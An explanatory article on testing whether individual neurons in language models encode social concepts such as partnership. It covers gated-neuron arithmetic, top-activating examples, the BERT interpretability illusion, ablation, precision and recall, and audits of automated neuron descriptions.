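# Do single neurons in language models carry social concepts, and how is that tested?

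## What a neuron is and what it would mean for it to carry a social concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network contains hundreds of thousands of small units, which researchers call neurons, and each neuron produces one number for every piece of text. When researchers look up the passages where a neuron's number is largest, they often find a pattern, and sometimes the pattern has to do with people. For example, a neuron may respond to "partner", "friend" or "sorry". That neuron could carry a social concept such as partnership or apology, or it could be reacting only to a string of letters.

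The question belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were the first units researchers used to interpret deep networks. Much of the field later abandoned neurons as too tangled to interpret and turned to units that a second network learns from the model's activity. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, including Tigges and colleagues at the company Goodfire.

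### From text to the residual stream

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of usually a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, of which Qwen3-8B has 36.

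Every layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything added so far. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as this running sum. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

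In models that write from left to right, attention lets the vector at each word draw only on that word and the ones before it, so anyone who tests neurons has to allow for word order. The vector at "partner" can contain information about the law firm in "the law firm made her a partner", but not in "her partner at the law firm", where the firm comes later.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. It takes in the residual vector x, computes a single number from it, the activation a, and adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by that number. In many current models the computation is:

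a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

contribution to the residual stream = a·w

The vectors g and u are the neuron's input weights, and w is its output vector. Training sets all three, and they stay the same for every text. To compute g·x, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one number that is large when x points the same way as g. (Many models rescale the residual vector first, in which case x is the rescaled copy.) SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between about −0.28 and zero. The first factor, SiLU(g·x), therefore works as a gate. When g·x is far below zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is well above zero, u·x determines how much of w the neuron adds and with which sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026)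 calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines only the amount and sign of the fixed vector w that the neuron adds.

Older transformers had one input vector for each neuron and set negative values to zero. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several designs with a second input vector and found that they filled in missing text somewhat better with the same amount of computation. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. The formula above is one of these designs, called SwiGLU. The dense Qwen3 models use it, and so do the baseline Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 models in *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures.

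A small example shows what the signs do. Suppose that x has two entries instead of thousands, and that g = (1, 0), u = (1, −1) and w = (0.5, −1). Three tokens with different vectors might then give:

| x | g·x | SiLU(g·x) | u·x | a | a·w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | 1.76 | (0.88, −1.76) |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 | (−0.88, 1.76) |
| (−2, −1) | −2 | −0.24 | −1 | 0.24 | (0.12, −0.24) |

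On the token in the middle row, the activation is negative, so the neuron adds 1.76 times −w. If w raises the score of "partner" as the next token, −w lowers it. But the recognisable content can equally be in −w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, and the −w it then adds makes the model more likely to predict the token "John".

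Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show in *GLUScope* that the bottom row, where two negative factors make a small positive activation, can matter. They examined a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the token "again". Its activations run from −5.12 to 3.48, and the texts at the positive extreme have no obvious pattern. The texts where "again" is a plausible next word, such as those that have just reached "once", appear when both factors are negative. The activation never exceeds 1.58 there, so someone who looked only at the neuron's strongest activations would have missed these texts.

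A neuron is usually said to "fire" when its activation is far from zero, whether positive or negative. Most activations are weak, and the model can largely do without them. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction error rose by 2.9%.

The number of neurons in a model depends on how a neuron is defined. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website on single neurons, counts each hidden unit as one neuron and lists 442,368 for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers of 12,288 hidden units. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts every column of an MLP weight matrix as a neuron, so the gate weights and the other input weights of one hidden unit count as two. This gives 835,584 neurons for Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 hidden units.

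SiLU and the multiplication act on each hidden unit separately, which gives training an incentive to line up useful distinctions with single units. This incentive is gone once the MLP has added all its output vectors together. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide between singular and plural verbs, and needed about a hundred times fewer hidden units than entries of the MLP's summed output. They suggest this difference in incentives as the likely explanation.

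### Social concepts and factual relations

A social concept is a concept about people in relation to each other, such as partnership, trust, warmth, politeness, or one person's view of what another believes. A concept of one individual does not qualify. For example, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* mentions a "Trump neuron" that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with the president. That neuron represents one person and his surroundings, even though it responds to other people too.

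Social concepts and social words overlap only partly. A request can be polite without "please", and "She thinks the keys are still in the drawer" describes a belief that may be false, using words that are not specifically social. Social words also have non-social uses. For example, `friend` is a keyword in C++, and "a sorry sight" involves no apology. A neuron that fires on all of these uses of "friend" or "sorry" is responding to the word's spelling rather than to a social concept.

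The literature also uses "relation" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with the social one. Liu and colleagues search for "relation-specific neurons", where a relation is a factual link between two entities, as in the triple (NVIDIA, company_ceo, Jensen Huang). Their twelve relations include a person's mother and a person's father, which sound social, but the task is to complete a fact with a name. A model could get every mother's name right without representing anything about what mothers and children are to each other. Similarly, a neuron that helps link companies to their chief executives is no evidence that neurons carry concepts such as trust or partnership.

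### Four claims about a "partner" neuron

Someone who reports a neuron for "partner" (the name given to one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B) may be making any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest with the kind of test each calls for.

1. The neuron fires on the word "partner". Test: run a large body of text through the model and inspect the tokens with the highest activations.
2. The neuron fires on the idea in other wordings ("my wife", "the man she lives with") and does not fire on other senses of the word, such as a partner in a law firm. Test: compare sentences that keep the word and change the sense with sentences that keep the sense and drop the word.
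3. The model uses the neuron when it handles the idea. Test: change the neuron's activation and see whether the model's handling of partners changes more than it does with control neurons.
4. The neuron does this and little else. Test: sample widely from the other texts that make it fire, and check what else changes when it is off.

Descriptions slide easily from the word to the idea. Neuronpedia, a public database of units inside language models, has an entry from the model Gemma-2-27B for which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that its main job is to "detect mentions of the word 'partner'". In the same sentence o4-mini glossed this as references to someone's partner, which is a different and stronger claim. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described the same unit as "partner and ported". If "ported" really belongs there, the common thread may be a few shared letters. (The unit is a feature that a second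 network learned, and not a neuron, although o4-mini's text calls it one.)

A neuron that tracks a topic can also be mistaken for one that detects a token. The introduction to *neuron explorer* (2026), a tool for examining neurons of Qwen3.5-4B, describes a case from Cammarata's essay in which automatic labelling, based on the strongest activations, labelled a neuron as detecting commas. The neuron actually tracks passages about Colorado. It fired most strongly on a comma because attention had carried the information about Colorado forward to that token. A neuron for partnership might likewise fire on "and" or on a full stop, and a test that checks only the word "partnership" would miss it. Cammarata also followed a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A test that used only the original string would miss this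 change.

The first two claims are about the inputs a neuron responds to, so neither kind of reading shows whether the model uses the neuron. A neuron may fire reliably on partners without affecting what later layers compute. To find out whether it affects the output, researchers switch it off, which is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a body of text. Arora and colleagues mainly use mean ablation in their evaluation, because forcing the activation to 0 can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

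Liu and colleagues studied facts, but their design would suit a social concept well. For each relation, they ranked the neurons of two Llama-2 models by how well each neuron's output separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others, and kept the top 3,000. They set these to zero and asked the models 50 new questions about the same relation, with subjects that had not appeared in the selection prompts. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. The drop therefore can't be explained by neurons that merely stored particular names, since the subjects were new, or by general damage, since random neurons had little effect. The experiment supports a claim about the 3,000 neurons as a group but doesn't show what any one of them does.

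The same experiment shows that it is much harder to establish that neurons do little else. Of the 3,000 neurons for "father", 2,053 were also among the 3,000 for "mother", partly because the two sets of prompts had many subjects in common. As might be expected, switching off the "father" neurons made the models worse at naming mothers. But switching off the neurons that link stars to constellations also made them worse at naming the continent a landmark is on, and in some cases switching off one relation's neurons made the model better at another relation. These neurons are specific in the sense that they matter more than random ones, but they also affect other relations.

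### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and letting the directions overlap a little. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. If a model stores partnership this way, the concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons that also serve other features, and a search for a single partner neuron will fail even though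 the model has the concept. Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, since a network with more neurons than features could still store each feature as a mixture of neurons. Researchers disagree about how far superposition applies to neurons; Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it only in the residual stream.

Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one accepts as a single concept. The Llama neuron that adds "John" is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. A neuron that fired on spouses, law partners and dancing partners would pose the same problem, because it could carry three concepts or a single broad concept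 of two people who have joined up for something.

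## Evidence from the texts that make a neuron fire most

The quickest way to get an idea of what a neuron does is to find the texts on which its activation is highest, called its top-activating examples. If these are full of wives and husbands, they show only that the neuron's very highest activations in one body of text fall on passages of that kind. Calling it a spouse neuron is natural, but it goes beyond what the list alone supports.

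### How researchers collect and read the examples

GLUScope, the tool by Gerstner and Schütze, mostly follows the usual procedure:

1. Choose a corpus. Gerstner and Schütze drew 45,734 texts at random from Dolma, an open collection of training text for language models. They cut each text at 1,024 tokens, which left slightly more than 20 million tokens in all.
2. Run the model over the corpus and compute every neuron's activation at every token.
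3. For each neuron, keep the highest values and their places in the corpus. GLUScope keeps 16 per list and admits each text only once, so a single document can't fill the list.
4. Display the passages with the tokens coloured by activation. GLUScope ends each passage two tokens after the strongest one, since later text cannot have influenced the activation.
5. Read the passages, look for what they have in common, and write a description. A person can do this, or a language model.

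The method takes little compute because one run covers all neurons. For OLMo-7B, the run took about five days on a single graphics processor, and GLUScope then needs 30 to 60 seconds to build the page for one neuron. The researcher also doesn't need a hypothesis, so the method can turn up neurons that few people would think to look for, such as one that responds to "once" when "again" is likely to follow.

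The lists also often show a clear pattern. Anthropic's *softmax linear units* (2022) used them to compare two transformer designs. In randomised and blinded tests, people judged after a quick look whether a neuron responded to something they could put into words, and they judged that more neurons did so in the new design. When a list mixes several themes, *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the top texts into groups and writes a separate description for each.

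### One neuron in four corpora

Most of the doubts about the method originate in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a Google model that reads a sentence in both directions and turns it into vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 entries in the vector that the last layer produces at a marker in front of each sentence, not a hidden unit of an MLP.

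The first corpus was 164,246 questions from the website Quora. Neuron 221 had some of its highest values on questions about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" or "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The second corpus given to the same model was 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. The top sentences for neuron 221 there reported events and opened with a date, such as one about an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the third corpus, 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top sentences described people pulling a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. The fourth corpus was 203,736 sentences from a random part of English Wikipedia.

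To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and showed annotators each neuron's top ten sentences from one corpus at a time. As controls, they mixed in lists of the top ten sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 entries) and lists of ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not which kind of list they were reading. They could note any shared property of wording, structure or topic. Two people annotated each list.

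| Ten sentences from | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither saw one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| the top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| a random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random sentences seldom produced patterns like those in the top lists. The patterns in the top lists were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with about 5 for random draws. But a neuron's pattern in one corpus rarely appeared in another. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

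Random directions gave patterns as clear as those from neurons, so a clear pattern in the texts that most activate a neuron can't show that the neuron has a dedicated role in the model. This finding may not fully apply to the hidden units of an MLP, because training is more likely to line those units up with useful distinctions than it is to do so for the entries of a summed vector. A study of MLP neurons would need its own comparison with random directions.

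Several of the patterns were social. Annotators wrote "Relationship advice" for Quora questions, and "Interpersonal relationships" and "Flirtation" for sentences from novels. Someone who had studied only the novels could have concluded that a neuron represented flirtation. Bolukbasi and colleagues list the patterns by corpus rather than by neuron, so it is unclear whether any neuron kept a social pattern when the corpus changed.

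### The geometric explanation

BERT turns every sentence into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and a neuron's value is the point's position along one axis. Suppose the easternmost houses in one town stand by a harbour and those in another stand by a factory. Each group looks uniform because neighbouring houses resemble each other, but "east" means neither harbour nor factory. Similarly, the sentences that make a neuron fire most in one dataset can resemble each other without showing what the neuron represents.

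Bolukbasi and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. They found that the corpora are separated in the space, since a simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from using only its vector. They then compared the distances between the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the full space. If a pattern comes from the neighbourhood, the two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. This difference is statistically significant across all corpora together (p = 0.0004), but both values are low, and the difference within each of the two Wikipedia-based corpora could be due to chance.

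Some directions can still be meaningful under this explanation. Some concepts may be global, meaning that they become more common along a direction wherever one starts. Others hold only within the region of one dataset, and others are clusters with no direction. To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and, for each neuron, sorted the sentences into five groups from lowest to highest activation. They checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs in any single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora.

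That remainder is small but too large for coincidence. About 1.6% of pairs moved in the same direction in all four corpora, while multiplying the single-corpus rates gives a chance rate of roughly 0.06%. The tokens that most often behaved this way were a quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". The pronoun "she" was also on the list, with 70 neurons. Steady changes in the frequency of "she" might reflect something about people, or only whether a text is a story.

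Unusual sentences add to the problem. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted even when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10% of sentences.

The patterns found also depend on the reader. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 lists, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 lists. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that readers bring their own expectations to such examples and can find a plausible explanation even for an arbitrary direction. A reader looking for social concepts is more likely to label ten sentences from romance novels "affection" than "short sentences with a pronoun", though both labels may fit. Blinded controls, which mix in lists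 from random draws and random directions, at least show how often readers find patterns in arbitrary examples.

### What the corpus leaves out

The list of texts that make a neuron fire most can only include texts from the corpus searched. If the corpus contains no apologies without the word "sorry", the list cannot show whether the neuron responds to them.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and a single sample text to find first-layer neurons that respond to properties of the surrounding text, such as whether the English is American or Commonwealth. Some of these neurons never activated on the sample text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) addresses the same problem in learned features, some of which appear dead because nothing in the corpus activates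 them. The researchers took the words that a feature makes more or less likely, had Google's Gemini write 150 sentences around them, and added 1,450 random strings of those words. These prompts activated some of the seemingly dead features, which were often easy to interpret.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) used artificial inputs instead of a corpus. The method started from a random input vector and adjusted it over 5,000 steps to raise one neuron's activation as far as possible. The input could become any blend of the vocabulary. For 924 neurons (again entries of BERT's summed vectors), the best artificial input reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word in a vocabulary of 30,522. The artificial inputs hardly resembled words. Their average similarity to the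 nearest word was 0.12, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words are a poor guide to what a neuron encodes. The result is weaker evidence about social concepts than it appears from the 3% figure. BERT never receives these blends as input in normal use, so the upper activation range they reach may not affect how it processes language. The comparison also covers only single words, not sentences.

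### A shared word or a shared idea

When a neuron's top passages all contain "wife" or "husband", the neuron could equally be responding to the idea of marriage or to those two words. The words and the idea nearly always appear together in ordinary text, so a longer list from the same corpus does little to show which it is.

The Quora list for neuron 221 has this weakness even without a change of corpus. The questions are all about songs, but they also share a sentence frame and contain quotation marks inside a quotation. Spelling can mislead in the same way. The coffee feature in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) also activates on coffins, and the two words share little beyond their first letters. If the word "coffin" had been rare in the corpus, readers of the top examples would have had no reason to doubt that the feature was about coffee.

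A list of the passages that make a neuron fire most can refute a claim about the neuron more easily than it can establish one. If half of the top passages for a supposed friendship neuron are C++ code with the keyword `friend`, the claim is doubtful. Even if all of them are about friends, the neuron may be responding to the word "friend" rather than the concept.

### Four sign combinations

In a gated neuron the activation is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), and each of the two factors can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to keep a separate list for each of the four combinations. For the "again" neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, the lists look like this:

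| g·x | u·x | Activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | no obvious pattern; the first is on "door", before "often" |
| + | − | − | the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | + | − | no obvious pattern |
| − | − | + | "again" comes next or would fit |

The neuron's weights explain the last row. Its output vector points towards "again", while both input vectors point away from it. When the residual stream already points towards "again", g·x and u·x are both negative, so the activation is positive and the neuron strengthens the existing prediction by adding more of "again". The activation stays small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. To reach even 1.58, the highest value in this row, u·x has to be −5.7 or lower.

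The combination in the second row, with a negative activation, accounts for 67.7% of all tokens, and the one in the last row for 17.34%. The weights alone would have misled Gerstner and Schütze, who expected g·x and u·x to agree in sign and the activation to be mostly positive because g and u are so similar. GLUScope solves the problem of signs but not that of extremes, because each of its lists still holds only the top 16. Its website also covers only a few selected neurons, since nobody could read the pages for all of them.

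In neurons without a second input vector, the words with the lowest values before the activation function show what keeps the neuron inactive, whereas in a gated neuron a strongly negative activation adds the output vector in reverse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron without a second input vector that reacts to verbs of speaking in a corpus of simple stories. Its highest values before the activation function, between 3.5 and 3.9, fall on words such as "said", "whispered" and "urged". Its lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, fall mostly on "is" and "are", and the activation function turns these into almost exactly zero.

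A neuron may carry information without switching between on and off. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that distinguish one language from six others. Both its method and an older one find neurons that are positive for the target language and negative for the rest. The older method misses neurons with the signs reversed, as well as neurons that have the same sign for all seven languages but a clearly different value for one. Politeness could work like this. A neuron with a value of 2 for blunt requests and 3 for polite ones would separate them well, but the texts that make it fire most might contain something else that raises its value to 8.

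### An invented spouse neuron

Suppose a researcher runs 10 million tokens through a model, and a neuron is active on 100,000 of them. Of the 100 tokens that activate it most, 95 concern spouses. Of all 100,000, only 6,000 concern relationships of any kind. A researcher who read only the top 100, which are 0.1% of the active tokens, would see a neuron that looks 95% specific to spouses, even though only 6% of the tokens that activate it concern relationships.

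Both figures can be true of the same neuron, for example if the tokens are distributed like this:

| Active tokens, from strongest to weakest | Number | About relationships | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| top list | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| next | 900 | 605 | 67% |
| next | 9,000 | 2,700 | 30% |
| rest | 90,000 | 2,600 | 3% |
| all | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6% |

The 6% should be compared with how common relationships are in the corpus. If 40,000 of the 10 million tokens (0.4%) concern relationships, the neuron is active on 15% of those and on about 1% of all tokens, so it does respond more to relationships than to other things. But anyone who took its firing as a sign of a relationship would be wrong 94% of the time, and would miss 85% of the tokens that do concern relationships.

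A small random sample of active tokens would fix this. In a sample of 200, about 12 would concern relationships, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 6% from 95%. Sampling from each band of the table separately would also show where the theme stops appearing.

Real units show a similar change as their activation falls. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a learned feature whose highest activations concern nuclear weapons and whose lower ones concern international conflict more broadly, such as troops going to Afghanistan. In image models, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature that responds to tennis balls at high activations and to the court at lower ones. Each of these features could represent a single idea that becomes vaguer. Likewise,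 if a neuron responded most to marriage and less strongly to family life, that would not seriously weaken the claim that it carries a social concept. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a case that is harder to explain as one concept in ResNet-50, an image classifier. One neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responds to different kinds of birds at different levels, so a neuron's activations do sometimes share a broader theme.

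### Whether the strongest activations matter most

A defender of top lists can reply that the weak activations are noise. An activation of 10 adds twenty times as much of the neuron's output vector as one of 0.5. Researchers at Goodfire found that a model can still largely function without its weakest activations.

The reply changes the figures for the spouse neuron, but not by enough. If the average activations in the four bands are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5, and every token counts in proportion to its activation, relationships make up about 18% of the neuron's total activity instead of 6%. If the lowest band has no effect and is dropped, 3,400 of the remaining 10,000 tokens, or 34%, concern relationships. To get back to 95%, the defender would have to discard nearly everything outside the top list.

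An experiment could test whether that is legitimate. A researcher could set the neuron to zero only on the tokens in the top list, measure how much the model's predictions change, and then do the same on all the other active tokens. The reply holds only if the second change is small compared with the first, both on text in general and on passages about relationships. Both comparisons are needed because a neuron that matters little overall could still help the model predict passages about relationships when it is moderately active.

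Oikarinen and Weng measured something close to this in ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded, for each image in a standard test set, how far the model's accuracy and its error changed. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the size of the changes, whether helpful or harmful:

| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
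|---|---|
| top 0.03% | 0.3% |
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

Strong activations do matter more per image. The top 0.2% account for seven to eight times their proportional share of the effect. But some popular methods describe a neuron using only its top 15 or top 100 images (the first two rows), which leaves more than 98% of the effect unexplained. The effect is more concentrated in the last group of layers, where the top 10% account for 39% of it, and is hardly concentrated at all in the first layer.

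A neuron's effect may be more concentrated in a language model than in an image classifier. If the neuron is exactly or nearly inactive on most text, the few thousand tokens that activate it most might account for most of its effect, though a list of 16 or 100 out of millions may not.

A feature's strongest activation can also have little to do with its effect on the model's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines learned features that activate heavily on the marker at the start of every text. One feature, described as "monetary values and financial information", reaches 156 on that marker, which has nothing to do with money. Adding this feature to the model's activity still shifted the output towards the described topic, though somewhat more erratically than adding other features did.

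## Evidence from predicting when a neuron fires

Researchers can describe a neuron from the texts that make it fire most, then use the description to predict how the neuron will respond to new texts. If a neuron responds to mentions of someone's spouse, it should fire on "her husband was late" and stay near zero on "the bus was late". Researchers can run many sentences like these through the model and count how often the predictions are correct. This test can refute even a description that fits all the original texts.

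### Precision and recall

The invented spouse neuron from the previous section fires on 100,000 of 10 million tokens, and 6,000 of those concern relationships. Suppose that the corpus contains 30,000 relationship tokens in all, instead of the 40,000 assumed there:

| | About relationships | About other things | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 6,000 | 94,000 | 100,000 |
| Neuron doesn't fire | 24,000 | 9,876,000 | 9,900,000 |
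| Total | 30,000 | 9,970,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on relationship tokens, or 6% (6,000 of 100,000). Recall is the share of relationship tokens on which the neuron fires, or 20% (6,000 of 30,000). A list of top texts can't show recall because it leaves out every token on which the neuron didn't fire.

A neuron can easily score well on precision or recall alone. For example, a neuron that fired on every token would have perfect recall but only 0.3% precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The spouse neuron's F1 score is 9%.

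These definitions treat the neuron as a detector of relationships. Many researchers instead treat the description as a detector of the neuron's firing, which swaps precision and recall (for example, Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*). The description "relationships" then has a precision of 20%, because the neuron fires on 20% of the tokens that fit the description, and a recall of 6%. F1 is the same either way.

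The research group EleutherAI uses this other convention in an example about a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers all the firings (high recall) but also predicts many that never happen (low precision). The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Its predictions are all correct, but it misses the firings after "won't".

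### How OpenAI scored descriptions

In 2023, checking descriptions by hand was too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, and to test the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the procedure:

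1. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which a neuron fires most, with the activation at every token, and ask for a short description.
2. Show GPT-4 other excerpts together with the description but without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at every token. Bills and colleagues call this simulating the neuron.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

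Suppose that a neuron responds to spouses only and that GPT-4 describes it as responding to "words for a partner of any kind", which is too broad. Two short sentences might give these values:

| Token | My | wife | arrived | late | The | law | partner | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

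The correlation is 0.99 on the first sentence alone and 0.64 on both together, so this description's score depends on whether the test sentences happen to mention a law partner.

Bills and colleagues scored most descriptions on a few of the excerpts on which the neuron fired most strongly, plus a few random ones. They included the strongest excerpts because most neurons fire so rarely that a random sample would contain almost no firing to predict.

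According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, the great majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Another limit is that a description of when a neuron fires can't show what effect the neuron has. The summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely next or might help count sentences.

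A high score also doesn't mean that the model makes special use of a unit. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions (mixtures of neurons) that GPT-4 could describe well, adjusting each direction step by step to raise its score. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. The search selected directions only for being easy to describe, so the results could include directions that later layers don't use.

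Correlation has a further weakness, which is that it takes no account of how much an activation matters to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Then they replaced the real activations with the neuron's average and measured the change again:

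ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the average activation)

The score is 1 if the predicted activations are as good as the real ones and 0 if they are no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead, because it takes much less computation and they found that the two measures agreed reasonably well.

### An audit of the best-scored descriptions

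Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions that should have been the most reliable. They took 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%) and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each, to test whether the neuron fires where it should. For the second, they searched a large corpus for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description, to test whether the neuron also fires elsewhere. They checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid.

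On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and 50% of the strings they fired on fit the descriptions. The average F1 score was 0.56. It was zero when Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions do contain information about their neurons. But they are wrong too often to rely on any single one.

One neuron's description was "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". The neuron fired on "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "She prepared herself for the interview". It also fired in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

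OpenAI's score did not help identify the better descriptions among the 300, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But all 300 scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can score so well. Suppose a description covers the years 2000 and 2001, but the neuron fires only on "2000". The top excerpts all contain "2000", and the random ones seldom contain "2001", so the error rarely affects the score. The same would happen if a neuron were described as firing on "words for a partner of any kind" but didn't fire on law partners. The score used five random excerpts for each neuron. If one excerpt in 10,000 mentions a law partner, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 1 in 2,000.

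The audit counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors may involve activations too weak to matter. A higher threshold might raise the 50% if the strongest activations fit the descriptions better. But it would lower the 64%, because the neurons would count as firing on fewer of the strings that fit.

Vague wording makes the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of those Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "partnership and related ideas" could cover marriage, contracts or trust, and almost any text about people would seem to confirm it.

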